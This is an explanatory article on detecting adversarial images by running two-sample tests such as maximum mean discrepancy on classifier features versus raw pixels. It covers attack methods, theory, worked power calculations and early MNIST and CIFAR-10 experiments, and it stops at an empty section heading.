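# Detecting adversarial images by their classifier features rather than their pixels

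## Adversarial images, classifier features and tests for a change in distribution

An adversarial image is an ordinary image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into fixed categories, mislabels it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a typical example, in which a neural network labels a photograph "whale" and a minutely altered copy "turtle", though a person sees a whale in both. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered image often fools classifiers of different designs.

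Much research tries to build classifiers that adversarial images cannot fool. Detection has the more modest aim of identifying these images without changing the classifier. One way to do this is to test whether each new group of images could have come from the same distribution as a set of clean images, which no attacker has altered. The defender can run the test on raw pixels or on classifier features, the numbers that a trained classifier computes from the pixels before it assigns a label.

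### How attackers make the images

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because fooling the classifier would prove nothing if the attacker could replace the whole picture. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a second image z is adversarial if it lies within distance ε of x, under a chosen distance measure, and the classifier's highest-scoring class for z is not c. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget.

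Most detection experiments measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. Digital images usually store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give the limit on this change, called the budget, in steps of 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every pixel by up to that much at once. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, tested budgets from 6/255 to 20/255, reasoning that a smaller budget leaves too little room to fool a well-trained classifier and a larger one destroys the image's content. The lower limit is debatable, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already altered a network's label for a photograph with a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026),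 in *USAD*, test budgets down to 1/255.

Two other measures are ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers, and ℓ0, the number of pixels that differ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. They are conventions that let researchers compare attacks.

The attacker searches within the budget for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label a poor score. Most attacks hold the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss. The gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The following attacks appear often in the literature on detection.

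- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss: x + ε·sign(∇L).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from many random points around the same image, found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start.
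- CW, after Carlini and Wagner, minimises a sum of two terms, one for getting the wrong label and one for the size of the change. A binary search sets the balance between them, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits that search with finding smaller perturbations than earlier attacks could.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label at all. It treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, jumps to the nearest point where the label would switch, and repeats until the label does switch. On two ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs) its average perturbation was less than a tenth the size of FGSM's.
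- Square, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random positions and relies only on the scores that the classifier returns.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed battery of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack called FAB, and Square. It has nothing to tune, which removes the temptation to tune it badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it left the classifier with lower accuracy than the original authors had reported.

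These attacks leave traces of different strengths. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while CW and DeepFool stop at about the smallest change that works, so a detector that does well on FGSM images may not do well on DeepFool images. The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. FGSM, PGD, CW and DeepFool need the classifier's gradients, and an attacker with this internal access is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output, which is enough for Square.

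### From pixels to features to a label

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and applies a simple fixed function to it. The result is the unit's activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In papers on detection, an image's features are usually the activations in the layer just before the scores, which USAD calls the penultimate layer. In ResNet-18, a network that many of these experiments use, this layer has 512 activations per image.

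Researchers often call a classifier's late-layer features "semantic features". Gao and colleagues argue that a network classifies well because it has learned to extract what distinguishes the classes, so the outputs of its late layers must carry the meaning of the picture. They support this with a plot in which the features of clean CIFAR-10 images cluster by class. Studies of what networks learn also lend the name some support. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) sums up earlier findings that low layers capture simple patterns and higher layers more abstract ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports single units that match the concept "tree" in networks trained without that label.

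Still, the word is a convention and doesn't imply that the features match what a person finds in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early that researchers had been using distance between network features to measure how different two images look to a person, and that adversarial images show this measure is flawed, because two images that look identical can land in entirely different classes. Detection depends on that flaw. If features tracked human meaning faithfully, the altered whale's features would look like those of any other whale. They might make the altered image detectable because they go wrong along with the label.

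Some detectors take their features from a general-purpose image model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. Here, "embedding" means a feature vector from such a model rather than from the classifier under attack.

### The two-sample test

An image source's distribution describes how often the source produces each kind of image. The defender has a reference set of clean images from a distribution P and receives a batch of new images from a distribution Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The two-sample problem is to decide from the two sets alone whether P and Q differ, and a two-sample test is a procedure for doing so.

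The null hypothesis is that P = Q, which here means that the batch is clean. The test computes a single number from the two sets, called the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number exceeds a threshold. Flagging a clean batch is a type I error, and the defender caps the rate of these errors in advance at a level α, usually 5%. Passing a batch that contains a shift is a type II error. Test power is the rate at which the test flags batches that contain a shift. A power figure means little without the type I error rate, because a procedure that flags every batch has perfect power.

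Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from clean images, even though their pixels barely differ. If they followed the distribution on which the classifier does well, the classifier would do well on them too. For example, a classifier that errs on 5% of clean images will not err on 90% of a large batch from the same distribution, so a batch with 90% errors came from a different one. The argument is sound, but a defender cannot compute the error rate without the true labels. The argument also does not establish how many images a test needs to find the shift without labels. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) caution in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that no test can guarantee its performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

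### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton and colleagues also supplied the statistic that dominates this literature, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. Choose a function that turns an image into a number, average it over the reference set, average it over the batch, and subtract. A poorly chosen function may show no gap even when the distributions differ, so the MMD is the largest gap that any function in a whole family of smooth functions can produce. Nobody has to search through the family. If it comes from a kernel k(a, b), a function that scores how similar a and b are, the answer has a closed form:

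MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. When P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. For some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, a result of zero also means that P and Q are the same. But with a polynomial kernel of degree two, the MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if they differ in other ways.

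From m reference images and n new ones, the defender estimates the quantity as

MMD² ≈ 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the pairing of an image with itself. That omission makes the estimate unbiased, meaning right on average.

As a small example with numbers in place of images, suppose the reference set is {0, 1}, the batch is {2, 3}, and the kernel is exp(−(a−b)²/2), which gives 1 for identical numbers and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The one pair within each set scores 0.607. The four cross pairs score 0.135 (0 and 2), 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.607 (1 and 2) and 0.135 (1 and 3), which average 0.222. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

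Other papers may give a different answer because a simpler variant exists for sets of equal size. This variant, which Gao and colleagues use, drops the cross pairs that share a position in the two lists. On the example it gives 0.60, or 0.94 if the batch is listed as {3, 2}. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) point out this dependence on order and prove that the gap between the two versions shrinks quickly as the sets grow.

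The kernel matters more. The example uses a Gaussian kernel with a width, or bandwidth, of 1. With a width of 0.1, every pair of different numbers scores practically zero, so the estimate is also practically zero and no longer shows the shift. With a width of 10, all the scores fall between 0.95 and 1, and the estimate drops to 0.034. The test can still detect a shift when the estimate is small, because the threshold shrinks too. Wei and colleagues explain that in large samples the test's power depends on the ratio of the MMD² to the standard deviation of its estimate. A defender can choose the kernel that maximises this ratio on one part of the data and then run the test on the rest.

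### Setting the threshold by shuffling

The usual way to judge whether 0.77 is large is a permutation test. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which images are labelled "reference" and which "batch". So the defender pools all the images, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. The results show how the statistic varies when the null hypothesis is true. For a level of 5%, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. Equivalently, the defender can report a p-value, the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one, and reject the null hypothesis when it is 5% or less.

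The four numbers in the example can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The unbiased estimate of MMD² is 0.77 for the real split, −0.12 for {0, 3} against {1, 2}, and −0.64 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. (The estimate can be negative, though the true MMD² cannot.) The real split gives the largest value, but it is one of only three, so the p-value is one third and a test at the 5% level cannot reject. With four numbers in each set there would be 35 ways to split them, so the p-value could be as low as 1/35 and the test could reject. Small batches limit the test in this way whatever the numbers represent.

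The threshold comes from the same data and kernel as the statistic, so the rate of false alarms on clean batches stays at or below 5% whether the test uses pixels or features, as long as the defender chose the kernel without using the images under test. Choosing between pixels and features affects the test's power. The limit on false alarms assumes that the images are independent draws from their source. Gao and colleagues warn that adversarial images may break this assumption, for instance when an attacker makes several versions of one photograph, and they replace plain shuffling with a method that allows for such dependence.

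### What a detector's verdict covers

A rejection means that the batch differs from the reference set in some respect that the statistic measures, but an attacker need not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues note that their test may also reject after a benign shift, an innocent change in the incoming images that alters the same properties.

A rejection also does not identify which images are adversarial. This kind of test is a batch test, which gives one verdict for a whole batch that may mix clean and adversarial images. The lower the share of adversarial images, called the contamination fraction, the weaker the shift. Zhou and colleagues describe how a service might work within this limit by keeping a queue of recent images, running the test each time a window fills up, and sending flagged windows to other defences or a human inspector. Grosse and colleagues, who advocated the batch test,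 thought it might be unacceptable where security is critical because it cannot pick out single inputs. They added a second mechanism, an extra output class that they trained the classifier to assign to adversarial inputs.

That second mechanism is a per-image detector, which scores each image separately. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and two adversarial ones score 3 and 5, the adversarial image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. On a service that handles a million clean images a day, a threshold that flags 1% of them raises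 10,000 false alarms, and a stricter threshold may catch few attacks even when the AUROC is high. An AUROC also can't be compared directly with a batch test's power, because power grows with the size of the batch.

The white-box attacker described earlier knows the classifier but may not know that a detector is testing the inputs. An adaptive attacker does know, and accounts for the detector when searching for an adversarial image, for instance by raising the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. Croce and Hein observe that stronger or adapted attacks broke most proposed defences, so a detector's success against unaware attackers counts for much less than success against an adaptive one.

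### Pixels or features

The kernel in the MMD can compare two images x and y by their 3,072 pixel values or by the 512 activations that ResNet-18 computes from those pixels. In the second case, the kernel compares φ(x) with φ(y), where φ is the network up to its penultimate layer, and the rest of the test stays the same. Gao and colleagues built their "semantic-aware" MMD test by using these activations in place of pixels.

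Wei and colleagues remark that a Gaussian kernel on pixels does a reasonable job of finding pixel-level changes in simple, aligned pictures such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, but would need huge numbers of samples to find a change in what more complex natural images depict. Adversarial images fit this rule poorly, because their pixels have hardly changed and a person still sees the same content, yet the classifier's output is completely different. The classifier's features are therefore the natural place to look for the shift. However, a network's layers discard much of the information in the pixels, and no test on the features can detect a shift confined to the discarded part. When the features come from the classifier under attack, a white-box attacker can also compute them.

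## Theory: what a classifier's features amplify and what they lose

The reason to test features is that an attacker has to change them to change the label, say from "whale" to "turtle", however faint the change in the pixels. The classifier's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features (the penultimate activations) plus a constant. The image affects the scores only through these activations, so two images with identical activations get the same label.

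The gap between the two scores sets a minimum for that change. Suppose the whale score leads the turtle score by 4 points, and let Δ be the list of changes in the 512 activations. The turtle score overtakes the whale score only when

(w_turtle − w_whale) · Δ > 4

where each w is the list of weights for one class, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The activations have to move a certain distance in a particular direction, and they have to move farther when the classifier is more confident about the clean image. The pixels face only a maximum, the budget.

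This argument covers single images. It doesn't show that the distribution of features changes, which a two-sample test needs. An altered whale could end up with the features of an ordinary turtle. If the attacker also gave an equal number of turtles the features of ordinary whales, the batch would have the same mix of features as a clean one, though the classifier would mislabel every image. Grosse and colleagues' argument guarantees that the distributions of images differ, because the true label depends on the picture, but it doesn't guarantee that the distributions of features do.

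Showing that real attacks produce unusual features requires evidence. In a plot by Gao and colleagues, the features of clean images cluster by class, while those of adversarial images do not. The plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it suggests a difference but does not measure it.

### How tiny pixel changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how changing each pixel by only a few steps can change an activation so much. If a unit computes w · x, a weighted sum of the pixel values x, adding a perturbation η changes its activation by w · η. When each pixel value can change by at most ε, the attacker increases the activation most by adding ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight. If the image has n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the activation increases by ε·m·n. For the same ε and m, the change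 is therefore larger in images with more pixels.

Suppose an activation is the sum of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, each measured in units of its own standard deviation and weighted by +1 or −1. If the pixels vary independently, the activation's standard deviation across clean images is √3,072, or 55.4. An attacker shifts each pixel by 0.05 of a standard deviation in the direction that raises the activation. On CIFAR-10 that is about 3/255, well inside the usual budget of 8/255. The activation rises by 0.05 × 3,072 = 153.6, or 2.8 standard deviations. If the attacker had chosen each pixel's direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled, and the activation would typically have moved by only 0.05 of a standard deviation.

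Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, in a direction chosen to cause errors. Training on images with random noise of the same size gave little protection against such changes, as a network trained that way still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, compared with 89% for a network trained only on clean images.

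Deep networks, however, do not compute a single weighted sum. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a different weighted sum in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a clean image and its FGSM copy lay in different regions, contrary to what the linear explanation assumes, and that the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This undermines the linear account as a full explanation of why adversarial images exist, and it means that sums like the one above are only a rough guide for deep networks. Detection by features requires only that small pixel changes produce a sizeable change in the activations, and the changed label already proves that they do.

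### Why classifiers rely on patterns that people miss

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training gives weight to directions that are so easy to push along. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these directions are good predictors of the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that f correlates with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker alters every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

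An artificial example uses images that look like pure noise, with 3,072 independent pixels of standard deviation 1. Every pixel averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. A single pixel is a poor guide to the class, but the sum of all the pixels sorts the images with 99.7% accuracy, because the two classes' average sums lie 5.5 standard deviations apart. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.1 towards the other class cuts that accuracy to 0.3%. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using this accurate but fragile feature.

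To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered CIFAR-10 images slightly until a standard classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A person might see a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a harsher version, they chose the wrong label by a fixed rule, such as labelling all dogs as ships. Anything a person would recognise in the pictures would then suggest the wrong class, but the new network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs.

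Some adversarial images do not fit this account. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that non-robust features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that exploit non-robust features from those that do not, and describes the latter as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

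Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioning whether non-robust patterns count as features at all. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they used supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, to extract robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They then trained other kinds of network on each version, including some that learn without labels by matching two views of an image or filling in hidden patches. They measured how well a simple classifier performed on each network's activations, as a fraction of the same method's result on ordinary images. Under supervised learning, the non-robust images scored 0.82 and the robust ones 0.85. The lowest scores across the different methods were 0.31 for the non-robust images and 0.79 for the robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of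 training.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of a feature. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a pattern predict the label, while Li and colleagues require it to be informative in general. The result of the mislabelling experiment holds under either definition. For detection, the objections affect which model's features the defender should use. By the margin argument, any successful attack moves the activations of the classifier it fools, whether it exploits a real pattern in the data or a quirk of the weights, but it need not move the embedding of a different model. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial images made against networks trained one way rarely fool networks trained another way, which is a reason to doubt that embeddings from a general-purpose model will respond strongly.

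Ilyas and colleagues' account also explains why the name "semantic features" can mislead. The penultimate activations combine recognizable features, such as ears and tails, with patterns that look like noise, according to how well each predicts the label. A change in these activations shows that the evidence the classifier uses has changed, but the pictures may still mean the same thing.

### What processing cannot add

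The main argument against features is that they are computed from the pixels and so cannot contain anything the pixels lack. Information theory makes this precise in the data-processing inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it as

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where z is any processed version of x, and the mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let x be an image's pixels, z its features, and y its source, either the clean reference distribution or the incoming stream. The features then reveal at most as much about the source as the pixels do. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distributions, makes at least as many errors on z as on x. An ideal detector would gain nothing from the features.

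The loss can be measured by the number of images a test needs. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) treats a two-sample test as a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on differences between the two sources, one pair of images at a time. If the sources are identical, no strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the test rejects the null hypothesis when the bettor reaches 20. If the sources differ, the logarithm of the bettor's money can grow on average by at most 2·JS(P, Q) per pair. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. Since log 20 is about 3, the test needs roughly 30 pairs if the limit is 0.1 per pair, and roughly 300 if it is 0.01.

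A test on features has the same kind of limit, computed from the distributions of the features, and it is never higher than the limit for pixels. The two limits are equal only if the features preserve the odds that an image came from one source rather than the other. Features can also lose all the information that distinguishes the sources. Ramdas gives the example of data with two parts, U and V, where U has the same distribution in both sources and V is always 1 in one source and always 0 in the other. V alone identifies the source, but a feature map that keeps only U makes the sources indistinguishable, no matter how many samples are used.

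Training gives a classifier no reason to preserve such a V. It penalises losing information about the label, and Turgeman and Tirer note that networks may discard whatever else the image contains. Ilyas and colleagues inadvertently show how much a standard classifier ignores. To build another of their training sets, they started from one image and adjusted its pixels until its penultimate activations approximately matched those of a second, unrelated image. The result tended to look more like the first image than the second. A feature test would have little to detect in a batch of such images, although the pixel changes were not limited to a small budget.

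The data-processing inequality describes an ideal detector, but a defender with a few dozen images is far from that ideal. Turgeman and Tirer studied a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two clouds of points from N training examples per class and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. They prove that for every finite N in their high-dimensional model, some projection to fewer dimensions lowers the error rate. The projection keeps the whole difference between the centres and drops dimensions that contain only noise. This helps because the classifier no longer has to estimate the centres along those dimensions from too few examples.

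Experiments with two-sample tests support this. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2019), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, ran tests on the hidden layer of a trained network, using sound recordings, photographs and brain scans. The tests' rate of missed differences was up to 35 percentage points lower than that of the best existing methods. Ramdas compared two streams of noisy handwritten digits that differed in how often each digit appeared. An MMD test on the pixels needed 977 pairs on average to find the difference, probably an underestimate because each trial stopped at 1,000 pairs. An MMD test on a small network's features needed 249. These shifts change what the images depict, and such changes are easier to detect in a classifier's features than changes nobody can see.

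Ramdas also found a case where pretrained features were less effective. The network had learned from upright digits, but the test had to distinguish 3s from 8s after both had been rotated by 90 degrees. Letting the network keep learning during the test made the evidence grow about 30% faster. When the difference was subtler, however, the extra learning delayed detection by about four pairs.

### A worked example

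A small calculation illustrates both the amplification and the loss. Each image has 3,072 independent pixels with a standard deviation of 1. Every pixel's average is 0.05 higher in the incoming batch than in the reference set. The defender has 10 images from each source and accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

The pixel test averages the 10 images in each set and subtracts one average image from the other. It then squares each of the 3,072 differences, divides each square by the variance of a difference, 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, and adds up the results. Because the differences are squared before they are added, the test works even if some pixels brighten and others darken. Without a shift, the total averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or 78.4, and it exceeds 3,201 in 5% of cases. The shift adds 3,072 × 0.05² / 0.2 = 38.4 to the average, about half a standard deviation, so the total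 exceeds 3,201 about 13% of the time.

The other test projects each image onto the direction of the classifier's weights, which gives one number per image with a standard deviation of 1. If the shift lies exactly along that direction, the averages of the two sets differ by the shift's full length, 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. The standard deviation of that difference is about √0.2 = 0.45, so the gap is 6.2 standard deviations. The threshold is 1.96, so the test detects the shift more than 99.99% of the time. If the shift is instead perpendicular to the classifier's direction, the projections have the same distribution in both sets. The test then flags the batch only at its false-alarm rate of 5%, however many images it uses.

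With 100 images per set, the shift adds 384 to the pixel total, which is nearly five standard deviations. The pixel test detects it 99.8% of the time in either case.

A real feature test uses several hundred activations. We can model this roughly by replacing the single direction with 512 perpendicular ones and running the same sum-of-squares test on them.

| What the test compares | Power, 10 images per set | Power, 100 images per set |
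|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 pixels | 13% | 99.8% |
| One direction, along the shift | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One direction, perpendicular to the shift | 5% | 5% |
| 512 directions that contain the whole shift | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 512 random directions | 8% | 62% |

Comparing fewer numbers is not enough to make a feature test better than a pixel test. On average, 512 random directions retain a sixth of the shift's squared length, and a test on them does worse than the test on pixels. They have to retain about 40% to do better. Even when they retain all of it, the power at 10 images is 34%, far below that of a test on the single correct direction. A feature test therefore depends on the classifier concentrating the shift, and it still needs extra samples because it also compares activations that the attack did not change.

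The data-processing inequality still holds, so features can't contain more information about an image's source than its pixels do. In this example, the odds that an image came from the shifted source depend only on its projection onto the direction of the shift, so keeping only that projection loses no relevant information. The pixel test had the same information but was not given the direction of the shift. The error formula of Turgeman and Tirer gives a similar result for sorting single images into the two sources. A classifier trained on 10 images per source would misclassify about 44% of new images using all the pixels, and 36% using 512 dimensions that contain the shift. A classifier built from the exact distributions of the two sources would misclassify 8%.

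### Power and the number of pixels

A better pixel test would not rescue the 13%. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the power of tests of this kind when n images from each source have d independent pixels with equal variance:

power ≈ Φ( −z·√(d/(d + nS²)) + S²/√(8d/n² + 8S²/n) )

Here S is the length of the shift divided by the pixels' standard deviation, z is 1.645 for a 5% test, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With S² = 7.68, the formula gives 12.7% for 10 images and 99.8% for 100, matching the steps above. For normally distributed pixels, Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can guarantee more power against every shift of the same length. They also prove that, for small shifts in high dimensions, an MMD test with a wide Gaussian kernel has the same power as a test designed for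 shifts in the mean. The example therefore also applies to MMD on pixels.

When the shift is small, the formula reduces to Φ(−z + nS²/√(8d)). The signal is nS² and the noise grows in proportion to √d, so detecting a shift of fixed length takes 10 times as many images when there are 100 times as many pixels.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that many researchers had overlooked this decline, partly because of a theorem that the error in estimating the MMD does not depend on the dimension, d. The theorem is correct, but the MMD itself shrinks as d grows. For two Gaussian distributions a fixed distance apart, they calculate that the squared MMD falls in proportion to 1/d when the kernel's width is the median distance between data points, the usual choice. With much narrower kernels, it falls exponentially.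 Because the estimation error does not shrink too, the test eventually cannot distinguish the MMD from zero.

The other reason was how researchers set up their simulations. If the mean of one distribution moves from (0, 0, …, 0) to (1, 1, …, 1), each added dimension increases the total difference between the distributions, so the test seems to cope well with high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the total difference constant, for instance by moving the mean to (1, 0, …, 0). They measure that difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. In these comparisons, power fell as the dimension rose for every kernel width they tried.

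Adversarial images can fall on either side of this distinction. An attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ budget changes every pixel, so the perturbation gets longer as the image gets larger, as in the simulations that Reddi and colleagues consider too easy. If the worked example used images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with the same shift of 0.05 per pixel, the pixel test would have a power of about 96% with 10 images per set. DeepFool and CW don't change each pixel by a fixed amount, so their perturbations need not be easier to detect in larger images. Whether pixel tests fail because images have too many dimensions therefore depends on the kind of attack.

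### How real attacks depart from the example

In the example, every image moves in the same direction. A real attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, and the pattern that gets one whale classified as a turtle differs from the one that works for the next, so the patterns partly cancel when averaged over a batch. The classifier's features reduce this problem because each perturbation has to move the activations along a difference between two classes' weights, such as w_turtle − w_whale. Ten classes have 45 such differences, all in a space of only nine dimensions. Very different pixel patterns must therefore all produce some movement in the same small part of the 512-dimensional feature space.

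Movements in that space can still cancel. Suppose the attack pushes half of the images 2.77 standard deviations one way along the classifier's direction and the other half 2.77 the opposite way. The average does not change, so a test that compares averages flags the batch 5% of the time, as it would if the shift were perpendicular to that direction. But the variance along the direction rises from 1 to 8.7, so a test that measures spread would detect the attack easily. MMD with a Gaussian kernel also responds to differences in spread, though Ramdas and colleagues expect it to need more images to detect them than to detect differences in the mean. Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks on real classifiers change the spread of the features, sometimes without much change in the mean, and they designed their test around that change in spread.

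The example also assumes that pixels vary independently. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so most of the variation lies in a small number of directions. This correlation makes the plain pixel test weaker. If the total variance of the 3,072 pixels stays the same but is spread equally over only 100 directions, and the shift lies in the other directions, the power with 10 images per set falls from 13% to about 6%, according to the more general formula that Ramdas and colleagues give for correlated data.

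The same correlation could make the shift very easy to find. If clean images hardly vary in a certain direction, even a small change in that direction stands out. The plain test misses it only because it adds up all the directions without accounting for how much each normally varies. Hotelling's test, a classical method, rescales each direction by its normal variation, which requires estimating how every pixel value varies with every other. For 3,072 pixel values, that means estimating about 4.7 million numbers. Ramdas and colleagues cite a proof that the test's power falls to the false-alarm rate as the number of dimensions approaches the number of images. A defender with tens of thousands of clean images can estimate the normal variation in advance, and may then find traces in the pixels that a classifier's features have discarded.

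## Experiments with pixel statistics

The earliest experiments suggested that a two-sample test on raw inputs works well. Grosse and colleagues tried one on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a collection of Android apps that includes malware, and blood-serum measurements from people with and without breast cancer. Only MNIST consists of images, and they are simple, at 28 by 28 greyscale pixels.

Grosse and colleagues measured the gap between clean and attacked digits with MMD, using a Gaussian kernel, and with the energy distance, which compares the average straight-line distance between images in different sets with the average distance within each set. They made some of the attacked digits with FGSM and others with JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, picking the ones that do most to produce a wrong label. Two more attacks targeted simpler classifiers, a linear one and a decision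 tree, which sorts images by yes-or-no questions about single pixels. For comparison, they also mirrored, blurred and subsampled clean digits.

To find out how many images the test needs, they ran it 200 times at each batch size, at the 5% level, and recorded the smallest size at which it rejected every time. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at that level.

| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance | Smallest batch rejected every time |
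|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean test images) | 0.105 | 130.9 | – |
| FGSM, up to 0.07 per pixel | 0.281 | 157.9 | – |
| FGSM, up to 0.275 per pixel | 0.603 | 214.0 | 50 |
| Attack on the linear classifier, 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 | 10 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.14 | 137.6 | 100 |
| Attack on the decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.10 | 130.7 | missed even at 500 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 | – |
| Blur | 1.021 | 128.5 | – |
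| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 | – |

(A dash means that Grosse and colleagues gave no batch size.)

The successful detections came under easy conditions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.275 is about 70/255, almost nine times the 8/255 that is usual for colour photographs. Pixels near the border of a digit image are nearly always black, so a change there stands out. The single-pixel attack left both statistics at their values for clean images.

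Sorting the digits by class before testing helped only when it used the true classes, which a defender doesn't have. With the true classes, batches of 50 were enough to detect both JSMA and the one-pixel attack. With the labels that the fooled classifier assigned, detecting JSMA still took 100 images, and the one-pixel attack still went undetected at 500. (The paper's text reverses this result, but these are the batch sizes it lists.) Mixing clean digits into the batch also weakened the test.

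Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their CW attack. The test missed batches of 100 adversarial MNIST digits and failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images.

### Why the test failed on photographs

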